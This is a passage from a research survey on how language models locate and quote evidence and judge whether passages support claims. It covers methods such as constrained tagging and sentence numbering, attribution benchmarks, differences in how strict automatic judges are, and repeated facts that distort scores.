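
Suppose the model has just written "Saint". The logits below are invented, and all other tokens are left out.

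| Next token | Logit | Probability without constraint | Probability with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| "-Gaudens" | 5 | 0.87 | 0 |
| " -" | 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Closing quotation mark | 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

With the constraint, the model will probably write "Saint - Gaudens", as Llama did in the real test. But it may also end the quotation after "Saint", which occurs in the source but is not the name of the town.

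Common tools for structured output can force a model to produce a valid list with the right fields, but they do not check that the text in a field was copied from the source.

LogitMatch helped most when the source contained errors that a model might correct. It raised F1 for marking mistakes in English learners' essays from 12.1 to 17.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.5 to 23.0 for a Mistral model. But F1 for marking names fell slightly, from 74.1 to 73.3 for Qwen3-8B and from 81.7 to 79.8 for Llama. LogitMatch also needs an occurrence number to handle repeated strings.

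Štulc and Drchal apply the constraint to tagging instead, which removes the ambiguity of repeated strings. Semin and colleagues had tried this but gave up because of difficulties where tokens meet the edges of tags. In *constrained tagging*, the model copies the source from the beginning while the program tracks its position. At each step, the model may write only the next piece of the source or part of a valid tag. It may end its answer only after copying the whole source.

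Suppose the model has copied the example source as far as "Since it opened in". It can now continue with "1931" or open a tag, but it cannot write "1932". If it opens a tag, the span begins at that point in sentence 5, so the program cannot confuse this date with the one in sentence 1.

A span may also have to begin or end in the middle of a token. In the study's data on translation errors, 22% of spans began or ended inside a word, often at a wrong grammatical ending. The program therefore compares tokens with the source byte by byte and allows shorter tokens wherever they match, so a tag can open or close between any two characters. The constraint applies only to the answer, so a model can still reason freely beforehand.

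Štulc and Drchal tested six models on six datasets. Without the constraint, 34.6% of generations miscopied the source, and the program discarded all their spans because it could not place them reliably. They also tested *context-based prompting*, a form of matching in which the model copies a few neighbouring words with each span to identify the occurrence. This lost 8.5% of spans because the copied context did not occur in the source. It lost 22.4% on a set of legal questions with long passages. Enforcing the output format with a tool did not help, and 9.2% of spans were still missing from the source.

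The averages for these other methods come from only two models with reasoning switched off, and one was very small. On the legal questions, the small model usually stopped copying after a few dozen tokens, and 99% of its unconstrained copies failed. Larger models would probably miscopy less than 34.6% of the time.

With the constraint, 56 of 255,312 generations (0.022%) failed, none because of a copying error. In some, the model never finished reasoning, and in others it reached its token limit partway through a correct copy.

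### Choosing the right span

Constrained tagging guarantees that a span has a definite place in the source, but the model can still choose the wrong span. On the legal questions, the model's spans averaged 138 characters, compared with 63 in the gold annotation. Even if a 138-character span contained an entire 63-character gold span, its precision would be only 0.46.

Constrained tagging may encourage excessive marking. As the model copies the source, it passes every possible span and each time must either open a tag or continue copying. The method missed fewer gold spans than the others on every dataset, but many of its extra spans were wrong or had the wrong boundaries. In news sentences, 12.8% of its spans had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% for context-based prompting.

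Context-based prompting was more accurate overall than constrained tagging on four of the six datasets. The two methods were about equal on average for translation errors and legal questions, but on legal questions the better method depended on the model. With reasoning off, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.8 with constrained tagging and 17.4 with context-based prompting, while the very small model scored 11.2 with constrained tagging and 38.6 with context-based prompting.

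Zhang and colleagues also found that restricting a model to the source is not enough to make it copy exactly. Under a simple rule that allowed only continuations of the source text, three small models produced exact copies 51.6% of the time on average across four tasks, compared with 51.9% with no constraint. The rule failed completely on contracts because the clauses had to appear inside a structured format that it did not handle.

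The paper's own method, CopyGen, adds a small trained component that helps determine where copying stops. It measures the gap between the logit of the next source token and the highest logit of any other token. The gap is usually large in the middle of a passage and small where the model is about to make a mistake. CopyGen adjusts the small gaps up or down so the model continues within the passage and stops at its end. This raised the rate of exact copies to 70.3%.

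In these tests, the instruction specified which passage to copy or which kind of phrase to mark. Choosing evidence for a claim is a less clearly defined task. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested models that quote supporting text inside their answers, and found them much worse at locating the exact evidence than at naming the right document. Constraining the output improved the choice of evidence, but the citations matched the meaning of their claims less closely.

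LogitMatch and constrained tagging both have to change the logits, so they do not work with services that return only text. Constrained tagging also takes time to copy the whole source, although the constraint itself does not measurably slow the model. On the legal questions, constrained tagging produced 3.6 times as many tokens as context-based prompting with reasoning off, and 1.3 times as many with it on.

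Tagging is also awkward when claims share evidence. Štulc and Drchal's instructions forbid overlapping spans, but two claims may rest on overlapping parts of the same sentence. A developer could have the model copy the source once for each claim, but with ten claims and a source of 30,000 characters, the model would have to write more than 300,000 characters.

### Numbering the sentences

A simpler approach is to number the sentences or lines of the source and ask the model for the numbers. A program then looks up the text, so the reader always sees the original words. The model's answer is short, and the method works with any model that can follow the instruction. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used sentence numbers this way when it had eight models mark evidence for claims in research papers.

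The model can still give the wrong number, and this error is harder to detect than a misquotation. If the model misquotes a sentence badly, the search fails and the program can report the failure, but if it writes 4 instead of 3, the program returns a real but wrong sentence, in this case the one about floods.

*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) measured a similar error. Six models had to find quotations in a US Congress transcript of about 2,800 sentences and return their start and end times. Since each sentence had its own times, these worked much like sentence numbers. When the transcript was in a common data format and the quotation came after it, 12% to 16% of answers were off by exactly one sentence. The rate fell to about 5% when the quotation came first and each sentence's text came before its times.

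McCammon also tested a two-step method for quotations that did not match the transcript word for word. A program first found the most similar part of the transcript, and a model then located the quotation within that short excerpt. The average cost of a correct answer fell from about 5.5 cents to 0.5 cents. For exact quotations, McCammon recommends an ordinary text search without a model.

Sentence numbers also limit how precise an answer can be. In the example, the first 46 of the 85 characters in sentence 5, "Since it opened in 1931, the Marden footbridge", are enough to support the opening date. If an annotator marked only those characters, a model that correctly answered "5" would have a precision of 46/85, or 0.54, and an F1 of 0.70. It could not score higher without a way to mark part of a sentence.

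Marking parts of sentences also makes it possible to add a missing name without adding a whole sentence. In an example from *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the evidence is a sentence about an unnamed reef that became a World Heritage Site in 1981. The annotators cut the sentence's irrelevant second half and added the nearest earlier clause that names the reef.

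In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) compared line numbers with copying on 96 questions about hospital guidelines. They scored the words in each answer against a reference answer made of selected guideline lines. The first two rows below show the results for GPT-OSS-120B. The last two come from a separate test in which GPT-5-mini answered questions about much longer national guidelines.

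| Guidelines and method | Average answer length in words | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, copied sentences | 45 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Hospital, line numbers | 109 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| National, copied sentences | 69 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| National, line numbers | 441 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

Line numbers captured more of the reference answer but also a lot of other text, especially in the long guidelines. The two prompts also asked for different amounts of text, so numbering alone may not explain the gap. For medical guidelines, Ive and colleagues consider the extra text acceptable in exchange for fewer omissions. Three clinicians reviewed the line-number answers to the hospital questions and found no major omissions, but they judged that 6.2% of the answers contained major additions.

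When James and colleagues inspected cases in which their eight models' selections differed, they found that the models had usually selected the same central evidence but different amounts of the surrounding text.

Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) combine exact spans with numbers in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*. A model first copies out the relevant words from a Slovak court judgment. A program then finds those words in the judgment and puts numbered tags around them, and later steps refer only to the numbers. Each span gets a stable label and doesn't have to be a whole sentence, although the first step still depends on how accurately the model copies.

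## Why models misjudge whether a passage supports a claim

Even the right passage, quoted exactly, may not support the claim. To judge support, a model has to compare each detail of the claim with the passage, combine facts if the claim needs several, and ignore facts from outside the passage. Older models often failed at all three. Models from 2026 rarely miss a plainly altered fact, but their judgments still differ on how much support is enough.

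### An early benchmark

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines claims and their cited evidence from seven existing datasets. It reduces the various labels to "attributable" and "not attributable", and includes equal numbers of examples with each label. Four of the datasets supply 13,322 training examples and a test set of 1,610. The other three supply a second test set of 1,686, which measures models' performance on unfamiliar data.

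The score was macro-F1, the average of each label's F1. A model that always answered "attributable" would score 33%. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the task, it scored 77.7% on the first test set and 81.9% on the second, but only 61.1% on questions written by experts in their own fields. Larger models had little advantage. On the first test set, GPT-4 scored 73.3% when prompted to reason before answering, and a fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters scored 73.8%.

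The researchers then examined 321 errors that GPT-3.5 made without fine-tuning. They attributed 66% to details that the model overlooked or misread, and 26.8% to differences between what the model and the annotators saw. The rest included trouble with numbers, missing common sense and confusion about the task. They took up to 50 errors from each dataset, so these percentages don't measure how often each type of error occurs in use.

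### Changed details

In the simplest case, the claim differs from the passage in one number, date or qualifier. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook that defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum but is cited for the claim that the series is a finite sum.

Leung and colleagues altered about 60% of the claims in a long report on 25 topics, using 19 kinds of edit. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether the cited pages supported the claims. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits, such as crediting the wrong person or understating a quantity, and nearly all claims that reversed the original meaning.

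Models therefore seem to overlook details much less often than in 2024, but this test may overstate their accuracy. Many topics were familiar, such as calculus and black holes, so a model could reject a claim about a finite Taylor series from memory, without comparing it with the page. False details about obscure topics, such as a little-known bridge, would be a harder test.

The newest models have also improved at reading evidence other than ordinary text. *SciTrue* (2026) tested models on scientific claims whose evidence was a table or a figure. Smaller open models did 11 to 14 points worse with figures than with tables, but the gap was only 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.8 for Claude Fable 5.

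### Partial support read as full

Suppose an answer says that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, and the cited passage lists Ledger among the film's stars without naming any roles. The passage supports only part of the claim, but a model can easily judge the whole claim to be supported because the actor and the film match.

The example comes from *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced CAQA, a benchmark of 161,174 examples. The researchers started from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Ada Pell, designed, Marden footbridge). For each question, a program extracted the facts needed to answer it. The program then deleted some of them to create partial support, replaced the answer to create a contradiction, or substituted unrelated facts to create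 irrelevant evidence. ChatGPT rewrote the resulting facts as passages.

Hu and colleagues tested how well 23 general language models and two older models trained to judge attribution could judge support. Partial support was the hardest label for most of them. GPT-4 did best but reached an F1 of only 45.6%, or 52.0% with a few solved examples in the prompt. The models usually mistook partial support for full support.

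Hu and colleagues also split 200 partly supported answers into smaller facts. Human annotators found support for 58% of these facts, while GPT-4 found it for 84% and GPT-3.5 for 93%. Models fine-tuned on CAQA made the opposite error and found support for only 18% or 19%.

Newer models seem better at recognising partial support. For *Verifiable by Construction*, two of the paper's authors labelled 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations without seeing DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels. The model's kappa was 0.86 with one author and 0.81 with the other, and the two authors' kappa with each other was 0.85. The sample was small, and DeepSeek agreed less closely with another model, Grok 4.3, on the full set (kappa 0.65).

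Even strong models have difficulty choosing enough evidence. In the same study, 14 models had to answer questions from clinical guidelines and back each claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied a word-for-word quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but according to the DeepSeek judge, the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5-mini, the share fully supported was 78.3%.

In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Of the model's 401 quoted claims that lacked full support, 347 had unsupported additions like this. Another 40 made a recommendation stronger than it was in the source, for example by changing "should" to "must". The rest applied a finding to too many patients or presented an association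 as a cause.

Most of the missing evidence was in the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. When DeepSeek searched those sections again, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Claude Opus 5 had usually based its claims on the guidelines but quoted too little of them.

### Support split between passages

The claim about the Marden footbridge's designer needs two sentences, read together, to support it. Hu and colleagues call this a concatenation because one fact leads to the next. In an intersection, several facts share a person or thing, and in a union, independent facts each support the answer.

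The table gives the percentage of correct labels for each kind of evidence. The first three models had no solved examples in the prompt, and the fourth had trained on CAQA.

| Model | Single fact | Union | Intersection | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.5 | 61.6 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 58.8 | 47.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 (14B) | 64.0 | 54.7 | 61.1 | 62.2 |
| Vicuna (13B), fine-tuned | 95.0 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 84.7 |

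The two GPT models lost up to 23 points when they had to combine facts, while the Qwen model had trouble mainly with unions. Solved examples raised GPT-4's score on single facts to 74.5%, but lowered its scores on unions and intersections.

Hu and colleagues suspect that models rely too much on shared keywords. In one of their examples, the claim names the soundtrack of a video game, and the passage says only that a designer worked on the game. Evaluators often accepted such passages because the game's name appeared in both texts. Relying on keywords would also make a chain of facts look complete when one fact is missing.

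Fine-tuning on generated passages raised Vicuna's F1 for partial support from 21.1% to 92.3% on similar passages. But when Hu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on 215 real answers that people had labelled, its overall score was only 38%, and its F1 for partial support was 24%. Further training on a few of these answers raised the overall score to 52%. Vicuna had apparently learned patterns specific to the generated passages as well as how to judge support.

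Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found a similar weakness in the fact-checker MiniCheck, which scored well below OpenAI's o1 on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Extra training on generated multi-step examples helped without lowering its scores on other datasets. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may combine passages better than the scores suggest.

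### Missing and conflicting evidence

A model may draw on its training to fill in a fact that the passage leaves out. In an example from AttributionBench, the claim is that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The passage's title names the season, and the text identifies the winner only as "Pickler". GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, but the human label was "not attributable".

Human readers also use outside knowledge when they judge whether a passage supports a claim. Seo and colleagues describe a claim about the "Red Devils" and a passage about "United". A model identified both as Manchester United and accepted the claim. An annotator who did not know the nickname could reasonably reject the claim.

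The instructions have to specify whether knowledge from outside the reference counts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria. Under the first, an answer fails if the reference does not support every claim in it. Under the second, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific claim that is false. Adding a true detail that the reference does not mention therefore makes an answer fail under the first criterion but not the second.

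Valjakka and colleagues compared the verdicts of seven model judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with human labels for 900 answers. The human annotators had used the second criterion. When the prompt used the first, the judges tended to reject correct answers that included extra details. Switching the prompt to the second brought most judges closer to the human labels. The references were short answers rather than passages, but the experiment shows that verdicts depend strongly on how the task is worded. To judge whether a passage supports a claim, a model needs to apply the first criterion, and a prompt that asks whether the claim is "accurate" may lead it to fill gaps from memory.

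Weak models can also reject facts that have a source. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model accepted only 65% of true new facts that came with a source, compared with 99% for phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model.

Models also have difficulty when the evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) used the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wore N-95 masks for long periods. Three models voting together chose "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, even though they could have chosen "conflicting".

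Xu then tested four current models one at a time on 150 claims with conflicting evidence. The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of it, but the models still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. They made a similar error about as often when evidence was insufficient.

Xu asked two of the models, in a new conversation, whether the evidence was two-sided. They said it was for about two thirds of the claims on which they had previously taken a side, so they had not always missed the conflict. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the dataset's own labels for conflicting evidence, which nobody has independently checked.

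### Different inferences

Sometimes a model infers more from a passage than a person would. One passage in AttributionBench describes a man who seems to have led the Party before he "fell out of favor with the regime". GPT-3.5 accepted this as support for the claim that he "became a traitor", but the annotator did not, since a leader can lose favour without betraying anyone. Of the cases in which the model wrongly accepted a claim because of an error over details, 41% involved unfounded connections like this.

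In other cases, the model fails to draw an inference that people find easy. Such failures accounted for 39% of the claims that GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected because of details. Another example in the paper shows how hard such cases are to classify. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the passage, by 2026 the team will have been absent from the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". GPT-3.5 rejected the claim, but the human label was "attributable".

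The human label was probably right, and the model missed an inference. A reader who understands "the finals" as the World Cup finals can subtract 24 years from 2026 to get 2002, and so reach the label. Li, Yue and colleagues disagree and blame the label, saying that nobody could reach it from the extract.

### Errors in the reference labels

Most of the examples behind the 26.8% figure involve a real problem with the data. The annotators who created the original datasets could often read the whole web page, but the benchmark gave the model only the part they had copied out as useful. Annotators also tended to judge the claims in an answer in order, so earlier claims helped them understand later ones.

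A model could therefore judge the extract correctly and still be marked wrong. In 15.6% of the errors, the extract was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and in another 11.2%, the researchers considered the label itself wrong. Adding the question or the full answer to the prompt did not raise GPT-3.5's score. The question sometimes led the model to judge whether the passage answered the question instead of whether the passage supported the claim.

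Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They ran four models on every example and kept those in which at least one model disagreed with the label and three model judges approved that model's reasoning. People then reviewed the remaining 344 examples and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases, together about 16% of all 1,749 examples. The model was clearly wrong in only the other 68.

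After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, o1's macro-F1 rose from 72.7% to 85.4%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 76.0% to 86.0%. MiniCheck gained less and fell from second place to fifth. The procedure somewhat favours models. The reviewers saw only labels that differed from at least one model's output, so they could not find wrong labels that matched all four. Still, errors in the data clearly accounted for a large part of the apparent gap between models and people.

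### Strict and lenient judges

Even with good labels, automatic judges differ in how much support they require. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five judges check the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The share of citations found unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the judge.

Tests on 208 examples with human labels help explain the range. A small model called AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims but rejected only 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted 46% and rejected 92%. Yet the two were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87, so they differed mainly in their thresholds for accepting a claim.

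The prompt can also change how much support a model requires before it accepts a claim. When Li, Yue and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to check every detail strictly, it wrongly accepted fewer claims but wrongly rejected more, and its overall score hardly changed.

Goo and colleagues propose using human labels to set the line. A program takes *n* citations that people have marked as unsupported and sorts them by the judge's score, from lowest to highest. To miss at most a fraction α of unsupported citations, it uses the score at position

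k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as its threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. The program then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the ninetieth. It will catch an unsupported citation with a probability of at least 90%, provided that the new citations resemble the labelled ones. A poor judge does not break this guarantee, but it will flag many good citations as well.

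Newer models also differ in strictness. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models checked claims that cited YouTube videos. GPT-5.2 labeled 12.2% to 18.7% of the claims unsupported, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast labeled 3.7% to 6.5% unsupported.

Only some current judges err mainly by rejecting good citations, although Leung and colleagues conclude that this is the general pattern. In their benchmark, the sources supported about 115 of 624 claims. The published scores imply that the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected about 54 of these and wrongly accepted about 12 unsupported claims, while GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected about 21 and wrongly accepted about 71. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.67 respectively.

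### Whether support is enough

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge could measure support perfectly and still judge citations poorly. In its main example, an answer about inertia cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script supports the sentence, so it receives full marks, even if the system also retrieved a physics textbook. A passage that partly supports a sentence can receive the lowest mark for precision, even if no better source is available and the citation would help a reader.

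Some sentences need no citation, such as those that repeat the question or add up figures given earlier. A measure based only on support may penalise these sentences or give them full marks, and either distorts the score.

To find out what people consider a good citation, Xu, Qi and colleagues had annotators review 1,200 answers from four models. The annotators first decided where each statement came from, and traced 13% to something other than the retrieved documents. For the rest, they proposed changes to the citations and rated them from 1 to 5. They left 67.8% of citations unchanged. Another 11.3% of their decisions added missing evidence, and 6.7% added a more credible source, a change that checking only for support would never prompt.

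Their automatic metric follows the same steps. GPT-4o identifies the statements that need citations and lists the changes that would improve them. It then gives a rating directly, and a formula calculates a second one:

rating = b + Σₖ dₖ × (share of changes of type *k*)

A regression on human ratings gives the constant *b* and the weight *d*ₖ for each type of change. For instance, a missing citation lowers the rating more than a redundant one. The final score combines the two ratings.

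The table compares this metric with two older ones by their correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. AutoAIS uses an entailment model to test whether the cited passages together support the statement. LQAC uses GPT-4o and allows for partial support.

| Metric | Single statements | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS (recall) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| LQAC (recall) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
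| CiteEval | 0.73 | 0.67 |

LQAC already achieved more than half of CiteEval's improvement over AutoAIS, so a stronger model probably mattered at least as much as the broader criteria. The comparison also favours CiteEval because the human raters followed guidelines that included credibility and redundancy. A metric that measures only support could not fully match their ratings, even if it measured support perfectly.

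## When the same fact appears in several places

Some of the mistakes that models seem to make in locating evidence are mistakes in the gold annotation. In the Marden footbridge example, sentences 1 and 5 both give the year, but if the gold annotation contains only sentence 1, a model that marks sentence 5 for the opening claim scores zero.

Such gaps are common because annotators often stop once they have enough evidence. FEVER, for example, is a widely used collection of 185,445 claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Its annotations are meant to give sufficient evidence for each claim, not all of it, as Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*.

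### How often facts repeat

Yuan and colleagues measured the problem in long documents that mix text, tables and charts, using 420 questions from two benchmarks. They took 220 from MMLongBench-Doc, which pairs questions with long PDF files and lists the pages that hold the evidence. The other 200 came from MMDocRAG, which gives a model 15 passages and images from a search and scores the model on which ones it cites.

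The analysis starts from the *fact unit*, a single fact that the answer requires. A question about a ratio has two, the numerator and the denominator. An *instance* is any region of the document that establishes the fact by itself, and a *copy* is an instance outside the gold annotation. A *strict copy* gives the same value for the same thing, such as "fully 92%" for "92%". A *loose copy* is vaguer or narrower, such as "about a third" for 33%. Regions that establish a fact only when combined are not copies, and neither are pointers such as "see page 16".

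The *equivalent evidence set* of a fact contains its gold instances and all its strict copies. For the opening claim, this set is sentences 1 and 5. The designer claim has two fact units, who designed the bridge (sentence 2) and where she trained (sentence 3), and neither has a copy.

One real example is a question about the highest percentage of voters who thought that an election had involved more mudslinging than earlier ones. The answer is 92%, and the gold annotation points to a chart on page 7. The number also appears in the text on page 7, and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

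In the main MMLongBench-Doc sample, 154 of 160 questions depended on facts with a definite location, and 19.5% of these had a strict copy outside the gold annotation. In MMDocRAG, 28.1% of questions had a non-gold passage or image that supplied a required fact by itself. Counting loose copies as well would raise these figures to 22.7% and 41.8%. A smaller MMLongBench-Doc sample, which the researchers had used to develop their procedure, had a much higher rate, 42.6%. They could not fully explain the difference and treat the main sample as the better estimate.

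Claude, a language model, annotated the questions following written instructions. Two people then annotated 60 of them without seeing its labels. They confirmed strict copies in 28 of the 30 questions where Claude had reported them, and found only loose copies in the other two. Both also found copies in 4 of the 30 questions where Claude had reported none. Claude therefore missed copies more often than it wrongly reported strict ones, and correcting for its errors would raise the rates to about 30–33% for MMLongBench-Doc and 34–36% for MMDocRAG. The correction is rough because it relies on only 15 questions from each benchmark where Claude had reported no copies.

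Repetition depends heavily on the type of document. Across both MMLongBench-Doc samples, 54% of questions about financial reports had a strict copy, compared with 4% of questions about tutorial slides. Companies give the same figure in several financial statements, and the text of a report describes its charts. In the main sample, 16 of the 30 affected questions had a copy in a different medium from the gold region, usually a sentence that restated a chart.

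In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) found even larger differences between collections of text. They split passages into single facts, used embeddings to find similar facts in other passages, and had a language model decide which were equivalent. In annual reports from six technology companies, 63.2% of the facts also appeared in another passage. The share was 49.7% in patents and 25.1% in US federal law, but only 1.4% in a set of Wikipedia passages. Tests on a Wikipedia benchmark may therefore reveal little of a problem that is common in business documents.

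### How much the scores change

To measure the effect on search, Yuan and colleagues ran four methods on 46 questions whose evidence had a strict copy on another page. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked page held the required evidence, first with only the gold pages accepted, then with any page from the equivalent evidence set.

| Search method | Gold pages only | Any equivalent page |
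|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 19.6 | 43.5 |
| E5 (text embeddings) | 19.6 | 39.1 |
| ColPali (page images) | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| ColQwen2 (page images) | 43.5 | 56.5 |

Accepting only the gold pages lowered the scores by 13 to 24 points. It also exaggerated the difference between methods, making BM25 appear 24 points behind ColQwen2 instead of 13. Across all 208 questions with a definite location, most of which had no copy, the scores fell by only 3 to 5 points. Mistakes in the benchmark's page labels, such as giving the printed page number instead of the position in the file, lowered them by another 5 to 10.

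The researchers rescored the citations in the published answers of 91 systems to the 200 MMDocRAG questions. They accepted strict copies as correct citations. They also counted a gold passage as found if the system had cited other passages that covered the same facts. The average F1 rose from 0.533 to 0.601.

The new scoring also changed the order of the systems. Among the 65 systems that originally scored at least 0.5, it reversed 11.4% of pairwise comparisons. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned for the task rose from 20th to 4th.

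Most of this reshuffling came from the change to recall. In 46% of the questions, the gold passages repeated one another, and under the original metric a system had to cite them all. This favoured systems that cited many passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cited 4.7 per question on average, while the fine-tuned Qwen models cited between 1.5 and 2.0. Accepting the copies as correct without changing recall hardly affected the ranking. A reference can therefore distort scores by listing every copy as well as by leaving some out.

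Still, most apparent errors are real ones. Only 11.4% of the citations that MMDocRAG's original metric counted as wrong were strict copies. *DocScope* (2026), another benchmark on long documents, found a similar share. Four annotators reviewed 150 pages that three models had offered as evidence, to find anything the gold annotation had missed. They judged that 16 pages (10.7%) duplicated the gold evidence and 4 (2.7%) held essential evidence missing from the gold annotation. Another 109 pages were related to the question but did not directly support the answer. In the other 21 cases, the model had relied on content that was irrelevant or contradicted its answer.

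*DocScope* counts only the four pages with essential evidence as true omissions, because the gold annotation was sufficient without the duplicates. But a metric that accepts only gold pages would penalise a model for citing either the essential pages or the duplicates. Together, these made up 11 of the 50 pages from GPT-5.4, compared with 3 of 50 and 6 of 50 from the other models. If stronger models make fewer real mistakes, gaps in the gold annotation will account for a larger share of the remaining apparent errors. These counts are too small to establish a trend.

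### What removing a passage can establish

Repeated facts also complicate the removal tests described earlier. If the model still gives the right year when sentence 1 is hidden, sentence 1 was not necessary. But the model may have used the document anyway, because sentence 5 also contains the year.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with a separate set of 157 facts, 59 of which had copies. The other 98 served as controls because their key words or numbers seemed to occur only in the gold region. In the main test, each model received six pages of a document, always including the gold page and any page with a copy. The researchers first covered only the gold region with a grey box, then covered every known copy as well. A text-only model received a marker in place of the hidden lines.

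The table shows the percentage breakdown of what happened to answers that were correct when nothing was hidden. The first three columns of figures cover facts with copies, and the last covers the controls.

| Model | Still correct, gold hidden | Still correct, all instances hidden | Wrong only when all were hidden | Controls still correct, gold hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 55.2 | 15.7 |
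| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 46.2 | 20.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 40.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 11.4 |

For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, hiding the gold region left the answer unchanged, but hiding every instance made it wrong. Hiding an equal area of unrelated text changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so losing text does not by itself explain the result.

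The exact percentages are uncertain because each model correctly answered only 25 to 32 of the questions with copies, and the researchers selected the facts instead of drawing them at random. They had also decided in advance to consider the method valid for a model only if at most 20% of its control answers survived, not counting questions it could answer without the document. InternVL3 narrowly failed this check at 20.4%, and GPT-6.1 failed at 28.4%. In most of the surviving cases, the fact was still visible somewhere, for example in a picture. Such oversights make the effect of copies look smaller, because the answer survives even when the researchers try to hide everything.

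Hiding one region shows whether that region is necessary, and hiding every instance shows whether the answer depends on the fact being in the document. Neither test identifies which instance the model used. If the model fails only when sentences 1 and 5 are both hidden, it may have used either one or both.

A procedure by Deng and colleagues is harder to interpret. A model judges a claim and cites evidence, a program deletes the cited sentences, and the model judges the claim again. This repeats for four rounds of deletion. On FEVER, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept 56% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. Deng and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy as a sign that the model relies on knowledge from training.

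After one deletion, another sentence that states the same fact could explain the result equally well. Further rounds of deletion make that less likely but do not rule it out, because the program deletes only what the model cites. If the model cites an irrelevant sentence, one that does state the fact can remain in the text until the end.

The weakness extends to methods that score passages by removing them at random. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text-only model and found that it split the credit between copies. When a fact had a copy, the gold passage scored about a third of what it did in the controls, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The scores of all instances of the fact added up to about the score of a single gold passage in the controls.

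Some systems hide the region that a model cites and withhold the answer if the answer stays the same. If such a system hid the gold region, it would wrongly withhold 86% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers about facts with copies, compared with 16% in the controls. *DocAttriBench*, which uses removal to choose its gold regions, kept 68% of the relevant MMLongBench-Doc questions without copies but only 37% of those with copies, so it has relatively few of the questions on which the removal test is least reliable.

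Hiding every instance requires a list of them, which most benchmarks lack. Yuan and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-VL write down the fact in the gold region, search the document for similar passages and check each one. Hiding the passages it accepted had 78% to 79% of the additional effect of hiding all the annotated instances. A simpler program that hid every block of text containing a key word or number removed the answer more often. However, it hid three times the area, and only 27% of the extra blocks were copies.

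The search found 47% of the pages that Claude had annotated as containing copies, and half of the pages it reported were false alarms according to those annotations. A person checked 28 of these apparent false alarms and found that 10 were strict copies Claude had missed.

### How much context to mark

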